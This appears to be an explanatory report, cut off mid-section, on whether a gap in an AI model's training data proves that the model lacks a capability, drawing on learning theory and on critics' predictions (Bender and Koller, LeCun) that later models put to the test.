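# How often missing training data has been wrongly cited as proof that an AI model lacks a capability

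## The argument from missing data and how to score it

The argument from missing data infers that an AI model cannot do X because X was not in its training data. By this argument, a model whose data held no Danish should not be able to write Danish. The inference is natural because chatbots, image generators and other modern AI systems get their abilities from examples, not from developers writing them in by hand. A developer gathers a very large collection of text, pictures or other material as training data, then runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model predicts that material well.

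Critics of AI use the argument from missing data to predict what models will fail at, and developers use it to reassure. Andrea Gagliano, senior director of AI and machine learning at the stock-photo company Getty Images, said in TechTarget's *Creating a clean generative AI data set with Getty Images* that the company's image generator will not produce Donald Trump because "it has never seen a picture of Donald Trump". When the missing material is dangerous, the same inference can serve as an inability argument in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and an inability argument is the part which holds that the model cannot cause the harm.

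Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The training data of model M contains no X.
2. A model can do only what its training data contains.
3. Therefore M cannot do X.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. Line 1 is about one particular collection, and anyone with access to that collection can check it. Line 2 is a general rule that the inference depends on, but speakers mostly leave it unsaid, and few would defend it in so bare a form. Rathi and Radford (2026) come close in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they write that "model capabilities directly distill their training corpora". They give this as a reason to try filtering, which means removing chosen material from the data before training a model on it.

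A milder rule has better support. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) points to a recurring finding in earlier work that how well a language model reasons depends on how often similar problems occur in its training data. But the argument from missing data has to show that a model can't do something, and this finding suggests only that the model would do it less well.

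### Which training data

Developers train a model in stages, so "the training data" can mean more than one thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set, such as radiological images. Reinforcement learning, which also comes after pretraining, uses feedback that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

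When people use a trained model, it can draw on material in its context without having learned that material in training. The context includes the user's prompt and anything retrieved from a search engine or database that the developer may have connected to the model.

The argument makes most sense as a claim about pretraining, which uses most of the training data. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training stages and from extra computation at the time of use. An outsider can therefore infer less about the finished model from a real gap in the pretraining data than when models were built almost entirely through pretraining.

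### What can be missing

"There was no chess in the data" could describe several different collections. One lacks the exact moves of a particular game but has thousands of other games. Another never mentions chess. A third has rule books and tournament reports but no game written out, so it covers the topic but not the task. A fourth might have many games in written notation but no pictures of a board, so the missing kind of data is images.

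Exact text is the easiest of these to search for, but its absence is still hard to establish. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained new models on what remained. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages, but only about 1% when a stricter filter also removed partial matches. Some passages were predictable anyway, such as runs of counting. But most of the apparent ability to recite unseen text seems to have come from near-copies and shorter overlapping fragments that the exact search had left in the training data.

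Topics also lack sharp boundaries. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, discuss machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data from a finished model, and their examples also apply to filtering. If "Paris is the capital of France" has to be removed, it is unclear whether "the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France" should be removed too, or how much ordinary chemistry should be removed along with bomb-making. Anyone who reports that a topic is missing has chosen such a boundary, and the material just outside it is still in the data.

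### What "cannot do" covers

The conclusion of the argument from missing data is that a model lacks a capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. A chatbot that never swears in ordinary use may swear fluently on request. For this argument, a model can do something if it does it when a competent person seriously tries to get it to, through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. Researchers call such an attempt elicitation.

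Missing data can change both a model's propensities and its capabilities. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made models less likely to generate toxic text and also worse at identifying it. The fall in toxic output is a change in propensity and does not prove that the models could not write an insult. The weaker identification is closer to a lost capability, though a lower score does not mean the capability is absent.

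It also matters whether X is an arbitrary fact or a derivable skill. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary because nothing else implies it, so a model that never saw it in training can only guess. Learning theory makes this limit precise. Adding two numbers that never appeared together in training is a derivable skill, since the rule for addition covers them.

Ruis and colleagues found some evidence of this difference in two commercial language models from the company Cohere. They took 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones for each model, and estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced the answers. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were somewhere in the sample.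 The influential documents for those questions tended to show how to solve that type of problem, with formulas or code. This fits the idea that a missing answer matters a lot for a fact but little for a skill, though it is only suggestive evidence about how models reason, because the influence scores are estimates, the documents are a sample of the full data and the mathematics was easy.

However, whether a fact is arbitrary can depend on the rest of the training data. The stranger's birthday is no longer arbitrary if the data includes a friend's post mentioning the stranger's fortieth birthday party "yesterday".

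### How the conclusion can fail

The simplest way this argument fails is through a leak, when material people thought was absent was in the training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, was trained on English documents but could produce basic French when given a suitable prompt. The English pages contained occasional short passages of French, such as quotations, and those seem to have been enough.

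A real gap in the training data may also not matter, because the model can work out what is missing from other data. The clearest demonstration is in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), where researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 only on distances and directions between well-known cities and places with meaningless labels such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a nearby city couldn't reveal the answer. No training example identified City 50337, but the model could name it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) got a related result with the later GPT-4o. They trained it on names and descriptions of invented chatbots, without any examples of their replies, and it could then identify at least one chatbot from its replies.

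Researchers disagree about how far this ability extends. The same experimenters whose model identified Paris from a table of distances call the ability unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns, and their model never learned some of the mathematical functions they tried to teach it by example. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reports that every model tested had only a limited ability to combine facts from training into a new one, even when the training text put the related facts side by side. These results cover models from 2024 or earlier, and the limits have probably changed since. In the Paris work, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. One clear success disproves line 2 as a universal rule, but the failures are a reason not to replace it with the opposite rule, that models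 will fill any gap.

Finally, someone can supply the missing material after pretraining, and a small amount can be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, written by a stronger model. Sometimes a paragraph in the prompt is enough. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), models solved more problems when the prompt supplied relevant definitions and formulas, and they generally improved more when it supplied solution plans and ways of checking the work.

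Researchers disagree about what the later stages of training add. Rathi and Radford hold that pretraining gives a model its capabilities and that later training only brings them out in usable form. If so, a gap in the pretraining data should be hard to fix without a lot of further training. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) offers possible evidence against this view. It describes how fine-tuning on chess data, followed by reinforcement learning, enabled a fairly small model to outperform the leading open-source reasoning models at chess. But the model's pretraining data presumably already included chess, so the result is good evidence that later training can greatly improve a weak ability and much weaker evidence that it can create one from nothing.

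### Four scores

An argument with two premises can go wrong in two places, and sometimes it goes right. Each case therefore gets one of four scores.

| Score | The training data | The model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False premise | X was there after all | Either result |
| False inference | X really was missing | Has the capability |
| Upheld | X really was missing | Still lacks the capability after serious elicitation |
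| Untested | The evidence does not test the claim | The evidence does not test the claim |

In an invented example, a critic writes that a language model cannot play chess because its training data held no games. Scoring this claim requires a definition of "play chess". *ChessArena* (2025) trained a model that performed well when the prompt listed the legal moves and poorly when it did not. That result leaves open whether the model can play chess, since even a program that picks at random from such a list never makes an illegal move. Here, "can play chess" means that the model can play whole games without a list and usually beat a casual player.

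Suppose a search of the training data finds forty thousand games that hobbyists had pasted into forum threads. The critic's argument is then scored "false premise", even if the model plays terribly and the critic was right that it lacks the ability.

Or suppose a thorough search finds no games, only rule books and chess journalism, and the model beats its casual opponents anyway. Concluding from the missing games that the model can't play chess is then a false inference. It is still false if testers had to fine-tune the model first, since capability includes what fine-tuning can bring out, but the amount of fine-tuning matters a great deal. If fifty games were enough, the model already had most of the ability, but if it took five million, the testers more or less built a chess model, and their success is weak evidence about what pretraining had left out. A score of this kind is much more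 useful if it includes how testers brought out the ability and how much data they used.

If the search finds no games and the model still loses after worked examples in the prompt, plenty of room to reason and a reasonable amount of fine-tuning, the claim is upheld because its prediction came true. The gap in the data may still not be the cause, since the model may be too small to play chess whatever its data contained. Training a second model by the same method with the games left in, and comparing the two, would test this. Yoon and colleagues insist on a similar comparison for unlearning, between the model that has unlearned the data and one retrained without it. They add that the retrained model may still answer correctly if the same information appears elsewhere in its data, which is another case of leaks.

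Many real cases will be untested. The developer may keep the data private and the only evidence may be one bad game from one low-effort prompt, or the product may refuse to play games at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about training data as limited and inconsistent, so outsiders often cannot check line 1. If the model plays well, the argument has failed even when nobody outside the company can search the data, but it is unclear whether to call the error a false premise or a false inference.

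### One model or every model

Suppose the critic's claim was about a 2022 model, and a 2024 model plays good chess after its developer added a million games. This doesn't refute the claim, because the critic's argument more or less implied that adding the games would help. To refute a claim about one model, someone has to test that model.

Claims about a whole type of model are easier to refute. "No language model will ever play chess, because text does not contain what chess requires" covers models that nobody has built yet, and one language model that plays well refutes it. Critics have not always made clear which kind of claim they were making, and the wording affects which models count as counterexamples. "No model that has learned from text without games will play chess" is also a general claim, but only a model trained on text without games could refute it, so a model with a million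 games in its data does not. Similarly, if the claim is about models that learn from text alone, a model that also trained on pictures of boards does not refute it.

### Which cases count

A case counts only if the speaker gave missing data as the reason for the claimed inability. People have made many wrong predictions about AI, but most rested on other grounds, such as the design of the models, their lack of a body, or a philosophical view of meaning. Counting those as failures of the argument from missing data would inflate its error rate. The same rule excludes safety claims that rest on some other barrier. An experiment in which researchers create a gap in the training data and observe the result can be excellent evidence about line 2, but it doesn't count as a case unless somebody had argued from the gap to an inability.

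Two similar claims about Getty's image generator are scored differently. Gagliano's remark about Trump counts because the stated reason was that the model had never been trained on a picture of him. About a year earlier, Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, had also said that the generator could not make political deepfakes. That claim doesn't count because, as O'Brien (2023) reports in *Getty Images’ up to $1.8 trillion lawsuit about AI plagiarism*, Peters's reason was that the tool automatically blocks requests for recognisable people. O'Brien also reports a demonstration in which the tool blocked a request to draw President Biden on a surfboard. This doesn't test Gagliano's claim, because the model might have been able to draw the picture without the block.

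## What learning theory says a gap in the data can rule out

According to line 2 of the argument from missing data, a model can do only what its training data contains. Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, supports something close to this for arbitrary facts. The support is weak for derivable skills, because a small share of the examples can be enough to determine the pattern behind all of them. How much a gap rules out also depends on the model, since two models with the same gap can behave quite differently.

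### Why data alone is never enough

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the problem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learning program has data on six kinds and has to predict whether the other two are tasty. Both might be, or neither, or only the first, or only the second. Whatever the program predicts, it will be right about both kinds in one of these four cases, right about one kind in two cases, and wrong about both in one. If the four cases are equally likely, its expected error is one half, the same as if it guessed by tossing a coin.

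The no-free-lunch theorem extends this to learning in general. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) showed that if all possible problems count equally, every learning method has the same average error on cases outside its training data, even one that always chooses the candidate that did worst in testing.

In a world like that, line 2 would be true, and a model would do no better than chance on anything its data left out. But as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, giving every problem equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, a thousand tasty breakfasts in a row would be no reason to expect another. Wolpert doesn't recommend the assumption either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he explains that performance outside the data depends on how well a learning method matches the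 problems it actually meets. The theorems still show that a learner needs a built-in preference for some answers over others, called an inductive bias, because the data is compatible with any answer about the unseen cases.

Neural networks, the type of model behind most modern AI, seem to have a useful bias. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Real datasets are far simpler than random ones, and neural networks also lean towards simple patterns. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, favoured simpler number sequences, as did untrained language models. Networks designed for images also did well on tables of airline delays, which have no visual structure.

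Wolpert had already objected to earlier attempts to refute the theorem this way, because a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about the world. His objection is fair as a point about the theorem, but it doesn't justify line 2. The argument from missing data is about models in this world, where the assumption has worked well. So anyone who infers an inability from a gap in the data also needs a reason to think the model's preferences will lead to wrong answers there.

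### Arbitrary facts

That reason is easy to give for a stranger's birthday. All 365 dates are about equally likely, so the theorem's equal weighting is realistic and a preference for simple patterns doesn't help predict the date.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this kind of fact to put a lower limit on how often a pretrained model makes false statements. In their set-up, each question has a fixed list of possible answers, and chance picks the correct one independently of all other questions. The training data contains N examples, each pairing a question with its correct answer or with "I don't know". The singleton rate, s, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by N. With at least 99% probability,

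error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

Facts that appear only once in the training data matter, even though a model can memorise them, because they indicate how much is missing. A birdwatcher who has seen most of the species on her list only once probably has many more left to see, whereas if she has seen each of them dozens of times, the list is probably nearly complete. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next sighting is a new species as the share of sightings that were of species seen only once. In the same way, a singleton rate of 20% suggests that about 20% of future questions will be about facts the training data lacked.

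Each birthday question has 364 wrong answers. With 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the second term of the formula subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so the model must give false answers at least about 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate below about 20.1% in this case, so the lower limit is close to the best possible. With less data the lower limit weakens, falling to about 8% at a million examples. At ten thousand the formula gives a negative number, so it no longer guarantees any minimum error rate.

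The result assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each fact has only one accepted wording, and that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Real data is messier, which could push the error rate higher. The result also assumes the model is calibrated, and this assumption is the most likely to fail in a finished product. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact makes none of these errors, but it is badly calibrated because "I don't know" appears more often in its answers than in its training text. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, and later training often makes them less so. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) deliberately miscalibrated models by concentrating probability on well-learned facts, and the models hallucinated less.

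None of this lets a model learn a birthday that was missing from its training data. Calibration affects whether the model guesses or abstains, but a guess still has a one in 365 chance of being right. This point matters more than the bound for the argument from missing data. It also means that a confident answer is not evidence of knowledge. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

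A random eight-digit code is the limiting case. There are 100 million possible codes, so a model with no other information about the right one has a one in 100 million chance of guessing it. A larger model or longer reasoning doesn't improve that chance. More attempts do, but a thousand different guesses still have only a one in 100,000 chance of including the right code.

The argument from missing data is about as strong here as it gets, but it still depends on the code being random. If the owner used a date from the past hundred years, there are only about 36,500 candidates, and a thousand guesses have nearly a 3% chance of success. If the code leaked or appeared in the prompt, the model would not need to guess.

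### Facts that the data makes more likely

Many facts are partly predictable, less arbitrary than a birthday but harder to work out than a sum. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give an earlier version of the bound, which assumes that every statement missing from the data is on average equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) show that under the original assumptions any learner has at most a negligible chance of stating a truth it has not seen, which would make scientific discovery more or less impossible.

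They therefore add a group of candidates that the data makes plausible but doesn't confirm or rule out. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them can expect one discovery for every false statement. If each has a 10% chance, it can expect one discovery for every nine false statements.

To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models on a November 2024 copy of a materials database, then asked them for chemical formulas that first appeared in the database between then and September 2025. The models received the chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure with the composition hidden. They recovered some formulas exactly, and recovered more when a larger share of the training examples came from sets of elements that appeared only once. The same happened when the models had to find a single edit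 to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity.

The prompts narrowed the search a great deal, and some answers may have leaked, since a formula missing from a database can still appear in the scientific literature. But the results suggest that a fact's absence from the data is a much weaker argument that a model can't produce it when the surrounding data makes some answers likelier than others.

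### One rule for a million sums

For facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 < 120523, Kalai and Vempala find "no statistical reason" for a language model to make things up. Three-digit addition shows why. Two numbers from 0 to 999 can form a million pairs, whose sums fill a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Each entry is one number for its row plus one number for its column. Anyone who knows that the table has this form can use the 1,999 entries in one complete row and one complete column to work out the other 998,001.

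Lee, Lee and colleagues use this structure in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) to explain how very small language models learned to add. They trained the models from scratch and tested them on pairs of numbers that were not in the training data. As the training set grew, accuracy jumped from roughly zero to 100% if the answers in the examples were written backwards, with the units digit first. Models trained on sums written the ordinary way never reached 100%. Backwards answers are easier because the model can work out each digit as it goes, whereas the first digit of an ordinary answer can depend on all the digits after it. The format of the training examples therefore partly determined whether the missing sums mattered.

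The same models struggled to add numbers of a certain length when the training data left out all numbers of that length. They had learned a narrower rule than the one children learn at school. It worked for pairs of numbers missing from the training data, but not for missing lengths. These were tiny models from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about what current ones can do. It does show that even when a general rule exists, a model has to learn a version of it that covers the missing cases.

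An answer can also follow from the data but take too much computation to find, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of decrypting a message without the key. Even when a model can derive the answer from its data, it sometimes fails for reasons that have little to do with that data. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. If the two had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference lies in the models.

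### A thousand scenes from thirty parts

Ten colours, ten objects and ten places are only 30 parts, but they make 1,000 possible scenes, such as a purple kettle on a beach. If a model has learned the parts separately and can combine them, it can draw all 1,000 scenes even if most never appeared in its training data.

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, prove a version of this for tasks with several steps. With T steps and D options at each step, there are D^T possible tasks. About D ln(100DT) training tasks, picked at random, are enough for a suitable learner to identify a new task correctly with at least 98% probability. For ten options and three steps, that means about 80 training tasks out of 1,000. The number is larger than ten because the random sample has to include every option at every step. The proof assumes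 unlimited examples of each training task and some demonstrations of the new one. It shows only that a suitable learner exists, so a particular model may do worse.

In their experiments, a model coped well with a combination missing from its training data, but failed when a part had never appeared in a particular role. The model saw strings of ten ones and zeros and had to work out from examples which three positions counted. The answer depended on whether those three positions held an odd number of ones. In one test, the training data never combined positions 4 and 6, and the model still scored 96.2% on tasks that did. In another, position 5 never appeared as the second of the three, although it could appear as the first or third. On tasks that put it second, the model scored 45.6%, about what guessing would give. In a simpler version of the task, models that answered without writing out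 intermediate steps barely beat chance on unseen tasks, however many training tasks they had.

Models often fail to meet the condition of learning the parts separately. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied models that recognise pairs of features in images, such as colour and shape. They prove that if a model represents each image as the sum of a colour component and a shape component, and these components are sufficiently independent, two pairings per colour and per shape are enough for it to generalise to the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 pairings would be enough to cover the other 80.

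In one experiment, image models trained from scratch with three values per feature and two pairings for each were almost perfect on pairings they had seen, but their accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on the rest. In a similar set-up, four times as many images of the same pairings did not close the gap. More varied pairings helped, and accuracy on the unseen ones passed 90% on most of the datasets once the training data covered more than three quarters of the possible pairings. Large pretrained image models did better than the ones trained from scratch but were still unreliable. The experiments tested recognition on mostly artificial images, so the numbers don't apply to a modern image generator. They do show that a model trained on a huge dataset can still be unable to recombine what it has seen if the dataset keeps repeating the same combinations.

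Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, describe two ways a model can fail on new combinations of familiar parts. It may store part of the answer under the exact combination it saw, so the separate parts add up to too little when they appear in a new combination. Or it may rely on a coincidence in the data. If every kettle in the training images is purple, the model may use the colour to recognise kettles and miss a green one. They derived both problems from a simplified mathematical model of neural networks and found similar behaviour in real image networks.

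The absence of a combination from the training data is weak evidence that a model can't handle it if each part appears in many other combinations. It is much stronger evidence if one of the parts is also missing, or always appears with the same other part.

### Tasks that need several facts

Practical tasks often need both rules and arbitrary facts. To get an old car radio working, someone might need the wiring layout, the fuse rating and a four-digit unlock code. The fuse rating follows from the power the radio draws. But if the manufacturer chose the code at random, a model that never saw it has a 1 in 10,000 chance with each guess, however much its training data covered electronics.

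Even patchy gaps in the data can make a model unreliable at a task that needs many arbitrary facts. Suppose a task needs ten facts, and each is available to the model with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are available is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the probability for each fact were 0.99, the chance would be about 90%, and if it were 0.5, about 0.1%. This is the best theoretical case for applying the argument from missing data to complicated tasks.

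But the 35% assumes the facts are independent, and facts about one radio tend to appear in the same manual. If all ten come from a single manual that has a 90% chance of being in the data, the model has a 90% chance of having all ten. Without any assumption about how the gaps are related, the chance could be anything from zero to 90%.

The calculation also assumes there is only one way to do the task. With three unrelated methods that each need their own ten facts, the chance that at least one is fully available rises from 35% to about 72%. A search tool that finds half of the missing facts raises the chance for a single method to about 60%. Trial and error can also fill a gap if there are only twenty possible settings and trying a wrong one does no damage.

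A model can fail at a long task even when its training data contained everything it needed, because it may make an error at one of the steps. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained models to translate a word through a chain of languages, and found that longer chains needed more training tasks than their theorem predicted. They suggest that small errors build up from one step to the next.

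## Critics' predictions that later systems put to the test

The critics in these six cases predicted that models would lack a skill, and learning theory supports the argument from missing data less strongly for skills than for arbitrary facts. Some critics also raised questions that testing a model's answers can't settle, such as whether the model understands them. Their prediction about a skill can therefore be wrong while those questions remain open.

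### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends by it, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that no amount of text is enough to learn meaning, because text supplies only one side of that relation.

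They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one islander's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It may manage small talk. But when the other islander describes a coconut catapult and asks for improvements, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" And when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the words with actual bears or sticks.

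Bender and Koller also describe two stricter versions of the test, without the story. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, and then has to give a program's output. In the other, it trains on English text and a separate pile of unlabelled photos, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. They admit that these tests are unfair, and say that "what's missing from the training data" makes them impossible.

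The octopus has no experience of the islands and has encountered little language, only two people's conversations. A web-trained model's data, by contrast, includes survival guides and descriptions of catapults. Bender and Koller hold that the amount of text makes no difference in principle, because the octopus may listen for as long as it likes. Their prediction therefore applies to web-trained models too, and they tried two prompts on GPT-2.

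Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 two prompts. The first was written as if by someone who was being chased by a bear and had only sticks. GPT-2 replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then rewrote the prompt as a story in which a survivalist is about to give advice. In one of the five continuations, the survivalist recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. Another suggested placing the sticks overhead to stop feeling fear. The second prompt was "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 continued it with seven, six, ten and five, and once without a number. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

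Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic was already wrong by the time of their conference in July 2020. Two months earlier, Brown, Mann and colleagues had introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Given a few solved examples in the prompt, its largest version got all the two-digit additions in their test right, and about 80% of the three-digit ones. GPT-3 had been trained only to predict text. Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would need to "memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to keep up with everything people might say, but a model that has learned a rule for adding doesn't need to memorise the sums.

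The other predictions have also held up poorly, though the evidence is less clear. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult. Current chatbots generally answer the bear prompt with standard safety advice, such as backing away slowly instead of running. As for running code, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) found in *CRUXEval* that GPT-4 could predict the output of 81% of a set of short Python functions when it reasoned step by step.

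Bender and Koller could reply that a modern chatbot is not a pure language model. They exempt systems that also learn from pictures or from examples labelled with their meanings. They also accept that the unit tests in GitHub code, which pair a program's inputs with its correct outputs, would partly ground a model whose developers had equipped it to interpret them. People's ratings of a chatbot's answers arguably carry information about what users meant. GPT-3's sums are stronger evidence against Bender and Koller, because GPT-3 had none of this later training.

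Bender still makes the larger claim. In a 2025 work quoted in Lupyan (2025), *Large language models have learned to use language*, Bender and Alex Hanna write that models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". Lupyan disagrees and compares the models with his five-year-old, who uses language very well without being able to explain its grammar.

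Better answers from models may not resolve this disagreement. Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that if models trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as models trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Critics could respond the same way to success at any task a model learns to do. *The Vector Grounding Problem* goes further by describing an octopus that might fool the islanders forever and still mean nothing by its messages, so its version of the argument predicts no failure.

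*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds Bender and Koller's proof convincing if meaning is defined as a relation between language and an outside reality, but not under every mainstream definition. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who separated a word's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. A model trained on text might capture sense even if it can't capture reference.

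*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the claim about reference more directly. It reviews evidence that the numerical representations models learn from text can be matched to those other models learn from images, accurately enough to find the right visual concept for a word. If so, text carries much of the structure of the visible world. But researchers often need some paired words and pictures to make the match, and Bender and Koller would count those pairs as grounding. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field is still "deeply divided" over whether models understand language.

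This report therefore classifies the claim that text-trained models cannot learn meaning as untested. It classifies the claim about what they can do as a false inference, because GPT-3 could add even though its training data did lack the link to the world that Bender and Koller thought addition required.

### LeCun's comparison with a four-year-old

Bender and Koller thought the quantity of text was irrelevant, but Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that there was too little of it. In a March 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that a large language model trains on about 10^13 tokens, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person reading eight hours a day 170,000 years to read. He compared this with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours and whose optic nerves, at roughly 20 megabytes a second, have carried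 about 10^15 bytes in that time. On slides from a talk at Harvard later that month, LeCun (2024) calculated that the child has taken in 50 times as much data as the language model, and that a child passes the model after 300 hours.

LeCun concluded that a system most probably can't build a model of the world by predicting words, because "there's just not enough information there". He meant a model that can predict how a situation will change, including as a result of one's own actions. His other reasons for doubting language models, such as that they produce one token after another without planning an answer, concern the models' design, so only the claim about information counts here.

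The byte count probably exaggerates the gap. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold much more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that the world is far richer than anything language can express. But elsewhere in the interview he says that attempts to learn by predicting video failed because no system can predict details like the texture of a carpet the camera hasn't reached yet, and that a world model needs only the details that matter for planning. If much of what a child sees is detail that doesn't matter for planning, a ratio of 50 to 1 is a poor measure of how much more the child learns about the world. Children born blind miss nearly all of this visual data and still learn how objects behave, although touch and hearing give them other physical evidence.

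Two years earlier, LeCun had made a narrower prediction that was easier to test. In a January 2022 interview with Fridman, he described putting an object on a table and then pushing the table. The object obviously moves too, but he believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on text and code, could already answer questions of this kind, and Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 found them easy. LeCun's argument was wrong, but nobody knows whether the mistake was in its premise or its inference. Some text may in fact describe objects moving with tables, or the models may have worked it out from text about trays, carts and earthquakes, in which case the lack of a direct description didn't prevent them from learning it.

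The broader prediction from 2024 is harder to judge. LeCun asked why AI could pass the bar exam but not clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 test episodes.

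Two days earlier, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) had ranked language models first and second in the company's index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system could do 43% of the tasks at least four times out of five, up from 25% three months earlier. Robots were still slow, and most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

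These results count against LeCun's general pessimism about language models, but they don't test his claim about text. Current models also train on images, so their data includes some of what he thought was missing. When Fridman raised this possibility in 2024, LeCun called the visual extensions of language models "hacks" and objected that developers had not trained them on video. The robots may also depend on other software that has learned to move. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned the basic movements.

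LeCun's claim that predicting words cannot produce a world model counts as untested. A fair test would need a strong current model that had never trained on images, video or robot data. The model could receive camera images as text descriptions and send its instructions to a fixed controller. If LeCun meant a complete model of the world, one good answer about a table wouldn't refute him.

### The full glass of wine

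In early 2025, people found that ChatGPT couldn't draw a glass of wine filled to the brim. It kept drawing a half-full glass, even after repeated corrections. Alex O'Connor, who makes videos about philosophy, discussed the failure in *Why Can't ChatGPT Draw a Full Glass of Wine?* (2025). The popular explanation was that photographs almost always show wine at the level people serve it, so the image generator's training data contained no full glasses. O'Connor compared this with the philosopher David Hume's view that people build their ideas out of earlier impressions.

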